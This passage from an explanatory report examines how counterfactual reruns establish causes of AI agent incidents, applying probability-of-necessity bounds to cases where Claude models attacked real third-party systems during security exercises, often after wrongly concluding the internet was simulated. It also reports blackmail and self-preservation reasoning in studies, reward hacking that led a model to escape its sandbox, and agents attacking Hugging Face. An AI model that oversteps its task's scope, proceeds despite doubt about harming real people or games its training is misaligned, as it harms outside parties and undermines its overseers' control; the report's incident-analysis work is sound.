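A counterfactual rerun therefore needs many runs with the suspected factor present, as it was in the incident, and many with it removed, all from the same branch point and with fresh random draws. Let p1 be the harm rate with the factor and p0 the rate without it. The incident can't replace the first set of runs because it is a single draw, and p1 could be 2% or 98%.

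The difference p1 − p0 is the change in risk, which a company needs to know when it chooses a fix. If a clearer request takes the deletion rate from 30% to 10%, it prevents 20 deletions in every 100 such runs. But a customer whose records were deleted wants to know whether that particular deletion would have happened even with the clearer request. Some of the runs that ended in a deletion would have ended the same way with the clearer request, and the two rates don't show which ones.

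Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define a quantity for this purpose. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a harm which did occur would not have occurred without a given factor. It turns the but-for test into a probability. Rates alone usually can't determine it, but they do confine it to a range. If the investigator decides at random which reruns keep the factor, the range is:

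max(0, (p1 − p0)/p1) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p0)/p1)

Suppose there are 100 equally likely random draws for the model, and each draw determines both whether the agent deletes the tables after the vague request and whether it deletes them after the clear one. Sixty draws lead to deletion after the vague request, and 20 after the clear one. If all 20 are among the 60, the clear request would have prevented 40 of the 60 deletions, so the probability of necessity is 40/60, or 0.67. If none of the 20 are among the 60, the clear request would have prevented all 60 deletions, and the probability is 1. Reruns can't distinguish these cases because nobody can see what the same draw would have done under both requests.

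The upper bound falls below 1 only when p1 and p0 add up to more than 100%. Suppose the agent deletes the tables in 60 draws out of 100 with either request. Only 40 draws don't end in deletion with the original request, so at least 20 of the 60 clear-request deletions must occur in draws that also end in deletion with the original request. The clear request would therefore have prevented at most 40 of the original 60 deletions, and the probability of necessity is between 0 and 0.67. A factor that doesn't change the overall deletion rate may still have been decisive in this run, if it prevents deletions in other runs as often as it causes them.

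The lower bound is exact if removing the factor never turns a harmless run into a harmful one. Tian and Pearl call this condition monotonicity. A p0 higher than p1 would disprove monotonicity, but a lower p0 isn't enough to prove it, so the investigator has to give other reasons for assuming it. This is easy when the change is a narrower credential, which can only take options away from the agent. It is harder when the change is a warning, which might draw the agent's attention to a system it would otherwise have ignored.

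Courts have often held an exposure responsible for a harm when it more than doubled the risk. Tian and Pearl show that more than doubling the risk puts the probability of necessity above one half. They call the courts' rule a conservative reading of "more probable than not", because the rule uses a lower bound, and the true probability may be higher. A factor that raises the risk without doubling it may therefore still have been necessary in a particular case.

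### Would a warning have stopped Opus 4.7?

Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind on Claude Opus 4.7's attack on the real company whose name nearly matched its target's. It edited the transcript in three ways to test which kind of evidence would have changed the model's behavior. The first edit inserted a domain registration record showing that the business was years old. The second added a banner to the output of one of the company's systems, saying that access was not permitted. The third added to the user's turn a more forceful note prohibiting access.

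Anthropic published percentages without the number of reruns. The smallest number that fits all the percentages is 48 per version, which gives the counts below. The last column is a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the true rate that works well with small samples.

| Version | Any action against the company | Reads only | Writes, attempts to bypass logins, or scans | Interval for any action |
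|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 69% (33 of 48) | 48% | 21% | 55% to 80% |
| Business record | 67% (32 of 48) | 50% | 17% | 53% to 78% |
| Banner denying access | 23% (11 of 48) | 21% | 2% | 13% to 37% |
| Operator's prohibition | 0% (0 of 48) | 0% | 0% | 0% to 7% |

The original run had no banner, so the factor under test is the banner's absence. The unmodified reruns give p1 and the reruns with the banner give p0. The probability of necessity is at least (69 − 23)/69, or 0.67, and at most 1. A banner would therefore have prevented at least two-thirds of the unmodified reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company from ending that way. This means that Opus 4.7 usually responded to a plain statement that it had no permission, but it doesn't make the company responsible for lacking a banner.

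For the absence of the business record, the same calculation gives a range from 0.03 to 0.48. Anthropic concluded that the record had no impact, as it had expected, because the model already accepted that the company was real. That is a fair reading of the average, but 0.03 applies to an individual run only if the record never provokes an action. A registration record might restrain the model in some runs and, in others, convince it that it has found the company it was looking for, and these effects could cancel out in the rates.

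The result also depends on what counts as harm. The "reads only" group includes both harmless browsing of the company's public pages and reading user data. If only the writes, bypass attempts and scans count, the banner cuts the number of harmful reruns from 10 to 1 and the lower bound rises to 0.9, although that figure depends on a single rerun. Investigators can also grade outcomes on several levels instead of yes or no. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, proved a single formula for the narrowest possible bounds when causes and outcomes have several levels.

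A language model graded the reruns, and Anthropic trusts the model's comparisons between versions more than any single rate. But the bounds depend on the individual rates. If the grader had wrongly flagged five harmless reruns in each of the two versions, the correct counts would be 28 and 6, and the lower bound for the banner would be 0.79 instead of 0.67.

### How many reruns are enough

The lower bound of 0.67 is an estimate from 48 reruns per version, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.42 to 0.81. On the best estimate, the banner's absence tripled the rate, which satisfies the courts' rule, but the interval for that ratio starts at 1.7, which would not. The effect of the business record is even less certain. The two-point difference is compatible with anything from the record lowering the rate by 21 points to raising it by 17, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate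 effect.

The number of reruns an investigator needs depends mostly on the size of the effect. At the usual 5% significance level, a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 69% to 23% requires about 15 reruns per version, while a fall from 69% to 59% requires about 360 per version. Investigators therefore have reason to start with the factors they expect to matter most, and to describe a small study with no visible effect as inconclusive.

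The agent never acted against the company in the 48 reruns with the operator's prohibition, but the true rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of n harmless reruns in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians therefore use the "rule of three", which says that after n harmless reruns the true rate is probably below 3/n. For 48 reruns this limit is about 6%. With p1 at 69%, the lower bound on the probability of necessity is then about 0.91, rather than the 1 calculated from the raw counts. Showing that a fix keeps the rate below 1% takes about 300 harmless reruns, and showing that it stays below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

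These figures are valid only if each rerun is a separate draw from the same starting point. If the 48 reruns came from a few different points in the transcript, reruns from the same point would tend to have similar outcomes, and the real uncertainty would be larger. The intervals also don't describe other runs. Opus 4.7 attacked the company in four runs, and Anthropic chose the one with the most aggressive actions for its closest study.

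### Choosing the branch point

An investigator can rerun the whole task or start just before the harmful action. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), a paper on managing what agents keep in their prompts, argues against rerunning the whole task because it is expensive and the new run may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change being tested. Its method holds the earlier steps fixed, edits only what the model sees at one decision, and compares samples from the original and edited prompts.

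A late branch point keeps the rerun close to the incident, but it can hide a cause that has already affected the steps the rerun keeps. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Thought Branches* with multiple-choice questions. They gave a model a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and picked 40 cases in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint, kept the first part of the reasoning and let the model finish 100 times. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they kept more of the reasoning, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small choices in the reasoning, so removing it from the prompt left much of its effect in place.

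The stale comment in the invented case, which called the live database "legacy", could work in the same way. If the investigator removes the comment but keeps twenty steps of reasoning that the agent wrote after reading it, the rerun may still end in a deletion, making the comment look irrelevant. The rerun should branch before the agent first encountered the factor. Where that isn't possible, the result shows only the effect of removing the factor from the branch point onward. Anthropic similarly warns that in its own reruns, a model may misbehave partly because it is continuing harmful behavior from earlier in the transcript.

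The agent's environment must match the edited history too. If an investigator removes an earlier mistake from the transcript but leaves the damage in the database, the model may encounter damage with no recorded cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp say that to measure the mistake's full effect, an investigator must either branch the run before the mistake or change the history and the environment together.

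An investigator may want to find the decision that settled the outcome. *Causal Agent Replay* describes a support agent that reads a customer's message containing a hidden instruction, decides to give a refund and then issues it. The tool call that issues the refund only carries out the decision from the step before. An investigator can test each step by having the model choose again from there and measuring how the harm rate changes. However, a rerun from an early, irrelevant step also makes every later choice again, including the decisive one, so the early step seems to matter. The paper therefore selects the latest step at which a new choice still changes the rate by more than sampling error, and calls it the point of commitment.

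This rule found the right step in an artificial three-step process, which is much simpler than an agent's run. Its result also depends on the number of reruns, because a larger sample can detect a small effect at a later step and move the point of commitment. An investigator should publish the harm rate for every step tested.

Where a rerun starts can change p1 even when the factor stays the same. When Anthropic reran a single turn from the moment Opus 4.7 discovered the real company, the model went ahead about 83% of the time, compared with 69% in the unmodified reruns of the authorisation experiment. The two tests may have differed in their starting point, length or definition of an action. A report that gives a harm rate therefore needs to state all three.

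### Edits that don't fit

An edit can leave the outcome unchanged either because the factor doesn't matter or because the new text is so out of place that the model ignores it. Two studies of reasoning text show how to tell these cases apart.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) reran a model's reasoning instead of editing it by hand. They took 20 solutions by a small reasoning model to ten hard mathematics problems and had the model continue 100 times from the start of each sentence. To measure a sentence's importance, they compared the final answers when the model kept the sentence with those when it wrote something with a different meaning. Sentences that made a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked mattered more than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces an answer after each sentence, had ranked the calculations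 highest. The calculations affect the answer, but the plan may already have made them inevitable. Similarly, the harmful command in an agent's log can look decisive even if an earlier step made it inevitable.

Macar and colleagues compared such resampling with hand edits. They used a scenario in which a model discovers private information and may use it for blackmail, and inserted sentences meant to discourage this, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. Handwritten sentences had little effect on the blackmail rate, and neither did sentences borrowed from other models or from the same model's other runs. When they instead resampled from the chosen point and picked a sentence with the intended meaning that the model itself had produced there, some insertions cut the blackmail rate by as much as 100%. About a quarter of the handwritten and borrowed sentences left the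 next stretch of reasoning unaffected, compared with 11% of the resampled ones.

A resampled sentence may add more than the intended meaning, such as the beginning of a different plan, and this could explain some of why it has a larger effect than a typed one. Even so, an investigator who types "Wait, is this the live database?" into an agent's reasoning and sees no change shouldn't conclude that doubt would have made no difference.

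Models can also reintroduce an idea later in their reasoning after an investigator removes it. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning before measuring its effect. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts. Their absence barely changed the outcome, and the models mostly still went on to blackmail, so someone reading the original reasoning might have wrongly taken self-preservation for the motive. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

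Text from outside the model, such as a banner, should look like something the company's system could have returned and appear where the system would have put it. It doesn't need to sound like Opus 4.7. Placement matters because it can change how a model responds to the same words. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, when researchers moved wrong claims word for word from a model's own reasoning into messages from a user, a tool or memory, the model explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often.

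This complicates the comparison between the banner and the operator's prohibition, because the prohibition was more forceful and also came from the user. Using identical wording in both places would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of its source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also recommend a placebo, an irrelevant insertion of the same length. The business record partly served as one here, since it was also an insertion about the company. It left the rate almost unchanged, so the banner probably worked because of its content.

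### When factors act together

Each of Anthropic's three edits changed one thing. Changing one factor at a time can mislead when its effect depends on another factor, as these invented deletion rates show. The middle column's two factors are a vague request and a broad credential, and the right-hand column's are the two redundant instructions not to ask before deleting.

| Factors present | Deletion needs both factors | Either factor is enough |
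|---|---|---|
| Both | 60% | 60% |
| Only the first | 0% | 60% |
| Only the second | 0% | 60% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% |

An investigator who removes one factor at a time will find that removing either the request or the credential lowers the risk by the full 60 points, so the two effects add up to twice the actual risk. Removing either of the two instructions alone will show no effect, as in the huntsmen case.

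*Causal Agent Replay* divides the effect among the steps of a run using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result. The rule adds the steps in every possible order and averages the change each one makes. In an artificial process where harm required two bad steps, the method gave them shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step almost nothing. The shares added up to 0.909, compared with a true value of 0.91.

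However, equal shares can hide what a repair team needs to know. Every factor in the table gets 30 points in both columns, but the team could prevent the deletion by fixing either the request or the credential, whereas it would have to remove both instructions. With two factors, investigators can easily test all four combinations and publish the rates. Ten factors have 1,024 combinations, so investigators have to choose which interactions to test or sample the orders, as *Causal Agent Replay* does.

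### Holding the luck fixed

Every rerun so far has used fresh random draws, so they give only a range for the probability of necessity. Some researchers have tried to narrow it to a single figure by reusing the original run's random draws and changing only the suspected factor.

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) proposes a way to do this for decisions with a limited set of outcomes. A Gumbel-max model adds a separate random number, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each option's probability and selects the option with the highest total. This selects each option at its correct rate, and all the randomness comes from the added numbers. After the event, the method draws a set of random numbers that would have made the observed option win. It then adds the same numbers to the logarithms of the probabilities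 under the changed conditions and checks whether another option wins. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of how likely each option would have been.

Oberst and Sontag tested the method on 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, to estimate what would have happened under a treatment policy that a computer had learned from the records. The method identified about 10% of the patients as having died when they would probably have lived under the new policy. For one of them, all five counterfactual histories ended in discharge, although the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model of the disease had left out glucose. The policy was actually worse than the simulated doctors. Oberst and Sontag present the method as a way to find cases for experts to check. An agent investigation that relies on a simulated tool could go wrong in the same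 way if the simulation leaves out something that affects the outcome.

Oberst and Sontag describe a deeper problem with the method. Suppose an agent deletes the tables in half of its runs, whether the request is vague or clear. Represent the chance involved in each run as a random number between 0 and 1, and suppose that after a vague request the agent deletes the tables whenever the number is below 0.5. After a clear request, it might delete them on the same numbers, in which case the wording made no difference and the probability of necessity is 0. Or it might delete them on the numbers above 0.5, in which case a clear request would have prevented every deletion that followed a vague one, and the probability of necessity is 1. Both mechanisms produce the same deletion rates, so no number of reruns can distinguish them.

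Using Gumbel-max means assuming one of these mechanisms. Gumbel-max keeps the original outcome unless the change made some other outcome relatively more likely, which is called counterfactual stability. That assumption is reasonable, but with one draw and two possible outcomes it implies monotonicity, so the answer is the lower bound. If Opus 4.7's choice to act had been a single draw of this kind, Gumbel-max would have given 0.67 for the missing banner, the lower bound the investigator already had.

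With more outcomes, the method can produce odd results. In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) give an example in which Gumbel-max raises an outcome's counterfactual probability from 0.60 to 0.65, even though the outcome could have happened in the original run and didn't. They prefer to calculate the range of probabilities across every mechanism that fits the data. In this example, the data alone allow any probability from 0 to 1, which is no help to an investigator. Adding two assumptions about how outcomes may change narrows the range to exactly 0.60.

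Researchers have since applied the idea to language models, which make one such draw for each token. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) inferred the noise behind existing text, altered the model, and regenerated the text with the same noise. This let them see side effects that ordinary sampling might have hidden. For example, a change to the model aimed at gender also altered unrelated text. They acknowledge that other mechanisms would fit the same model, and defend theirs mainly by its simplicity and long use in studies of human choice. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same approach and likewise favors the token the model originally chose.

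That preference makes less sense for an agent. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In the counterfactual, it meets a lion, and option 2 now means facing the lion. Keeping the token noise fixed makes the agent more likely to pick option 2 again, even though that was the cautious choice in the original run. Long outputs cause a similar problem. Once an edit changes the agent's first sentence, the noise that originally helped select a table name may be applied to an unrelated word.

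Pona and colleagues instead carry over the meaning of the choice, such as caution, and look for actions with that meaning in the new situation. In a text game and two writing tasks, their counterfactuals were more consistent in meaning than the token-based ones. The method needs only samples from the model, but someone has to decide which meanings to preserve. If an investigator classifies Opus 4.7's first choice as "finishing the task", the counterfactual agent will tend to attack despite the banner, but if they classify it as "acting within its permission as it understood it", the agent will tend to stop.

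An investigator with an open-weight model may have the original seed and sampling software, and so not need to guess the sampling mechanism. The result of the but-for test could then depend on a detail such as the order in which the software lists the tokens, which nobody would accept as the reason a database was lost. It is safer to publish p1, p0 and the range they allow, and to state the assumption behind any narrower figure.

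## What reruns showed about four Anthropic incidents

The four incidents from Irregular's security exercises have at least five possible causes: the open internet connection, a task the model could not finish, its reading of the evidence, its willingness to risk harm, and its training. Anthropic tested several of these by editing transcripts from three incidents and letting the models continue for one to ten turns. A Claude model simulated the tool results in the longer reruns, and language models graded the outcomes. Anthropic reported no reruns for the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

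### The open connection

Investigators hardly need a rerun to establish that the open internet connection was a but-for cause. Without it, the models would have had to break out of the exercise to reach anyone, as OpenAI's models did in the case disclosed that July. Anthropic searched its recent internal tests for similar escapes and found none that reached an outside system, although models had made use of some badly configured environments. The connection doesn't explain why the models used it to attack strangers.

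The prompts' false statement that there was no internet access is another possible cause, since it gave the models a reason to doubt signs of a real system. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording is sensible, but Anthropic has reported no rerun with the false statement removed or reworded, so the effect of that statement is unknown.

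### A task with no way out

Two of the models were working on a task that had become impossible. The internal research model's target machine was set to run for only 24 hours and shut down partway through the exercise. The model searched for it, reached the public internet and eventually attacked neighbouring machines on the target's network, gaining access to one.

Anthropic tested whether a permitted exit would have prevented this. It changed the instructions to let the model end the run with a command, without penalty, if a fault in the environment made the task impossible and the model gave a valid reason. The model quit within four turns every time when the rerun started at the point where it found its target gone. It quit within ten turns only 40% of the time when the rerun started about a hundred actions later, while it was debating whether the internet was real.

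A run that has ended can't cause harm, so the harm rate from the first branch point was zero with the exit available. The lower bound on the probability of necessity is therefore 1, whatever the harm rate would have been without the exit. Sampling error aside, the lack of an exit was a but-for cause of the attack. The new instructions offered a way out, promised no penalty and hinted that the environment might be faulty, and the test can't show which of these changed the model's behavior. An investigator would have to test them separately to explain the behavior, but a company that only wants to prevent a repeat can add all three.

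The early version of Opus 4.6 did have an exit command, but it was broken, so all eight of the model's attempts to abandon the task failed. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reported that the session ended only when the model used up its computing budget. The counterfactual here depends on ordinary software rather than a model's choices. A working command would have ended the run at the first attempt, before the model touched anyone else's machine, so the broken command is also a but-for cause.

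An impossible task is a weaker explanation for the other two incidents. Opus 4.7 had taken about 1,800 actions against its intended target without success, but Anthropic doesn't report that the target was broken. Mythos 5 chose its harmful plan within the first 70 actions, after reading a document inside the exercise that pointed towards it. Anthropic is unsure whether the exercise's designers intended a solution of that kind.

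Since August, Anthropic has asked testers to confirm that every exercise can be solved in principle. The internal model's exercise might have passed that check, because it became impossible only when the target shut down.

### Signs of a real system

If Mythos 5 published its malicious package because it misread its surroundings, clearer evidence should have changed its actions. To test this, Anthropic restarted the model from action 58, when it was surveying the systems it could reach and had done nothing harmful, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to the package. At each point, the researchers edited or inserted a tool result to make the internet look more real or more simulated, for example with genuine or fake certificate details, and let the model continue for five turns.

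The edits changed what the model wrote. In reruns from action 67, its reasoning allowed that the target might be real about 11% of the time, rising to 88% with the more realistic evidence. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns from that point regardless of the evidence, and in roughly 74% to 89% of reruns from action 58. In one rerun, it wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

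The edits had less effect on the model's answers to a direct question. When asked after the rerun whether its actions might affect real people or systems, the model said they would or might 10% of the time without edits, 17% with realistic evidence and 3% with signs of a simulation. The margins of error for the 10% and 17% figures overlap.

It worked much better to tell Mythos 5 explicitly, in a line of a tool result, that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. In these reruns, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

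These results suggest that Mythos 5 would hold back if it was certain the target was real, but not if it was unsure. If so, the harm required the model both to remain unsure after reading the evidence and to be willing to act anyway. The model would probably have stopped at some point in nearly 1,900 actions if it had read the evidence more fairly, and it would have stopped at the first serious doubt if it had been more cautious.

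The internal research model gave a similar result. When Anthropic replayed the period in which the model debated whether the internet was real, the model wrongly concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation, so the original error was not a rare accident. When the researchers gave it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it recognized this and never tried to attack those targets. However, it always began searching for other targets that might be simulated, so that it could still finish the task. Correcting the mistake would therefore have protected the owners of the first targets, but the model could still have mistaken another real system for a simulated one.

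Järviniemi and colleagues found that explicit statements did not always prevent the attack in reruns of the UK AI Security Institute's incident. They made 16 clarifications to Mythos 5's summary of its work and added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 reruns, which is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 30%. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because the incident, the wording and the position of the text all differed. The instruction was in a summary that the model worked from for up to 50 turns, whereas Anthropic's line appeared in the result the model had just received.

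### Reminders and momentum

Anthropic directly tested the effect of a reminder's position. Starting near points where Mythos 5 took harmful actions, Anthropic inserted a user message telling the model that only the systems named in the task were in scope and not to interact with any others. It then varied how many turns of the model's own work came between the reminder and the action.

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
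|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The model always continued without a reminder, so the upper and lower bounds on the probability of necessity are equal. The probability that a reminder would have stopped the model is about 0.9 if the reminder came last, but only 0.4 if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, in which a few turns of the model's own activity can override an instruction. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the internal research model and Opus 4.7.

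Some of the effect may come from the interruption itself, since these runs had gone on for many hours without a human message. A placebo message in the same places would show how much.

The reruns don't establish whether a line about scope in the original prompts, which had none, would have prevented the incidents. The line would have been dozens or hundreds of turns old by the time it was needed, and the reminder lost most of its effect within three turns. But a model may treat its original task instructions differently from a message that arrives midway, and it might never have formed the harmful plan if the limit had been there from the start. Testing this would require full reruns of the exercise with and without the line.

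### How lucky was the decision to stop?

The internal research model backed off in only 5.5% of reruns when Anthropic restarted it from the moment it recognised a real company and let it take up to ten actions. Its decision to stop at that moment in the original incident had looked reassuring in July.

If that 5.5% chance of stopping applied independently to every stretch of ten actions, the model would have stopped within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 500 actions 94% of the time. But once a model has given reasons to continue, it may keep making the same decision, in which case some runs would never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

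The company's name seems to have mattered. When the researchers replaced it with a fictitious name or made other identifying details look fake, the model never stopped. But the model rarely stopped even before these changes, so it would take about 53 reruns without a stop to make chance an unlikely explanation. Anthropic reports the percentages but not the number of reruns.

The researchers also wrote the beginning of the model's next piece of reasoning. When they wrote that the situation was real, the model stopped every time, and when they wrote that the internet was simulated, it never stopped. Neutral text, which serves as a placebo, led it to stop 14% of the time, far too rarely for inserted text alone to explain the jump to 100%.

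The internal model therefore had some reluctance to harm real companies but seldom acted on it unprompted. Opus 4.7 accepted throughout that its target was real and, for the most part, held back only when told it had no permission. A better grasp of what was real would not have been enough by itself to make either model stop reliably.

### Other models in the same position

To see whether other models would have done the same, Anthropic put nine models at the points just before the harmful actions and sampled one turn from each. The table gives, for each of three models, the approximate share of reruns in which it did not go ahead.

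| Model sampled | Mythos 5's run | Internal model's run | Opus 4.7's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model from the incident | 23% | Near 0% | 17% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | 48% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

Mythos 5.1 held back much more often than the original model in every case. Opus 5 did so in two cases, but in reruns of the internal model's attack it held back even less often than the internal model had. Age doesn't neatly explain the pattern, since Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, both older models, refused to go ahead in about 85% of reruns of the internal model's transcript.

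The researchers also restarted the models from the point where the internal model had recognised the real company. Mythos 5.1 backed off in about 14% of those reruns, Mythos 5 in under 1%, and the other models, apart from the internal one, never did. Even the model that backed off most often usually continued the attack, so a better model was only a modest safeguard once an attack was under way.

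Anthropic warns that these tests don't reliably predict how Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 would behave in such an exercise, because each model is given a context full of another model's actions and then takes a single turn. The tests could make a cautious model look less safe than it is, because they start it with a harmful plan already made, at a point it might never have reached on its own. A model might also refuse mainly because the earlier text is unlike anything it would have written, which would make it look safer than it is when following its own plans.

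The comparison is also slightly unfair to the original models. Anthropic chose moments where those models had gone ahead, which tends to select points where they were especially likely to do so. A fairer test would include moments where the newer models had misbehaved. When Anthropic instead ran the models through rebuilt scenarios from the beginning, the two newer ones again caused severe harm less often than Mythos 5, so the improvement is less likely to be only an effect of continuing from another model's context.

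A newer model may also behave better because it suspects it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think this partly explains why Opus 5.5 did better than earlier Claude models in their reruns, since it mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment evaluation. They left GPT-6 Astra out of their incident analysis because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results.

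### The training comparison

Training is the hardest candidate cause to test because an investigator can't remove it from a transcript. But Anthropic could approximate a counterfactual rerun by comparing models that shared the first part of their training and then diverged.

The difference between them was in what Anthropic calls alignment environments, training tasks designed to teach a model where to stop. One kind adds a legitimate obstacle that makes an ordinary task impossible, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic had early versions of these environments ready when it was training Mythos 5, but worried about their quality and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, by an amount within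 the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version as Mythos 5.

After the incidents, Anthropic measured biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, running each five times and having a model grade the severity from 1 (best) to 10. A checkpoint from midway through training averaged about 5.2. A model trained from that checkpoint with more alignment environments scored 2.8, and the released Mythos 5, trained from the same checkpoint without the added environments, scored 4.1. Anthropic is "reasonably confident" that leaving the environments out was a mistake, and thinks it probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad behavior.

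This is good evidence that the choice of training affected biased reasoning. The released model also improved after the fork, so the later training didn't create the bias but removed less of it than it could have. Several things weaken the link to the incident:

- Each path had one training run. The 60 test conversations give a fair picture of each finished model, but they don't show how much the scores would vary if Anthropic trained the same two models again.
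- The version released as Mythos 5 also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic doesn't say whether the comparison model is the version it had rejected. If it is, the penalty may account for part of the difference.
- The scores come from invented scenarios. Anthropic reports no rerun that put the comparison model at action 67 of the real transcript, which would test directly whether the extra training would have prevented that decision.

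The scores also don't match the incidents closely. Production models from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.8 averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9, slightly worse than Mythos 5, although Mythos 5 produced the incident Anthropic finds most concerning. Greater ability or persistence might explain why a similar bias did more damage, but the scores can't establish that.

### Why Anthropic names no single root cause

Anthropic also searched training records for when Mythos 5 might have learned to reason this way. A classifier flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% near the end, whereas the rate should have risen if training had rewarded such reasoning. In most of the flagged episodes, the model was bending a rule or guessing at an answer key, which is much less serious than attacking a stranger's computer.

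A narrower search found behavior more like that in the incident. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behavior on the grounds that the website or application was simulated. These cases clustered in computer-use tasks where a fault had made the intended solution unavailable. The environments were in fact simulated, and Anthropic suspects that so much practice in simulations may lead its models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. But this behavior also declined during training. In the relevant tasks, Opus 5 showed it more often than Mythos 5 did late in training (0.21% against 0.14%), yet scored much better on the biased-reasoning test, at about 1.7.

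Another possible cause is reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn its training rewards by cheating. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating. In simulated scenarios, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked third parties. The same model before that training and several public Claude models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that a large amount of such training can produce this kind of behavior, but not that the much smaller amount left in Mythos 5's training did. Anthropic hypothesizes that flaws in its environments were "at least partially" related to the incidents, but rejects the idea that cheating in training was the sole cause.

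A single root cause would also have to explain why the models went wrong in different ways. SecurityWeek highlighted that the early Opus 4.6 never reasoned that it was in a simulation. It treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning and raised the possibility of an unrelated victim in only 1%. A tendency to assume that the environment is simulated can't explain that run or Opus 4.7's. The models also came from training runs months apart, with different mixtures of tasks. These differences support Anthropic's refusal to name one cause, although the support would be stronger if the company had tested its training hypotheses on the incident transcripts themselves.

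### Which causes the evidence supports

The verdicts below differ mostly in how directly anyone has tested the cause against an incident.

| Candidate cause | Verdict | Most useful missing test |
|---|---|---|
| Open internet connection | But-for cause of all four incidents | None needed |
| False statement about internet access | Suspected | Full runs with the statement removed or reworded as an instruction |
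| No working way to quit | But-for cause for the internal model and the early Opus 4.6 | The exit without the promise of no penalty |
| Biased reading of the evidence | Shown in Mythos 5 and the internal model; probably necessary for the harm | Full runs with clear evidence from the start |
| Willingness to act despite doubt or without permission | Shown in Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7; likely in the other two | Full runs with explicit limits in the prompt |
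| Too little alignment training | Contributed to biased reasoning in Mythos 5; suspected for the incident | The comparison model at action 67 |
| Cheating learned in training | Suspected | A matched model trained without the flawed environments, rerun on the transcripts |

The comparisons between versions of a transcript deserve more confidence than any single rate, because Anthropic relied on model graders and could not check all of their decisions by hand. Mythos 5's rates, like Opus 4.7's, also varied with the test. Mythos 5 went ahead in about 77% of single-turn reruns from action 67, but took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of five-turn reruns from the same point.

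Hundreds of reruns can't make up for having only seven original runs, because repeated sampling from one transcript shows how a model responds to that history but not how often it would create a similar one. The evidence is weakest for the fourth incident. Anthropic relied mainly on an early checkpoint's reasoning and answers, and offered only a preliminary judgement that the incident was no worse than the others.

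Anthropic also chose the branch points, wrote the edits and used its own models to simulate and grade the results, while judging its own products. Some of its conclusions reflect badly on it, including the one about the training environments, and it published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its reading. The UK institute's separate work supports the findings of biased reasoning and recklessness in Mythos 5, but the institute studied a different incident and worked in close contact with Anthropic. Järviniemi and colleagues could not assess the role of alignment training because that would have required detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

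METR may be able to find out more. Its agreement with Anthropic covers all four incidents, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and interviews in which employees may share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend it. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet.

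## What outside investigators could establish at OpenAI

METR published the results of a similar inquiry at OpenAI two weeks before Anthropic announced that agreement. It investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hundreds of agents took part, so the investigators had to explain how they behaved as a group, and had six days at the company to do it.

### The attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. From July 7, the company launched at least tens of thousands of agents on several models, including the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls the "highly-persistent internal model", or HPIM.

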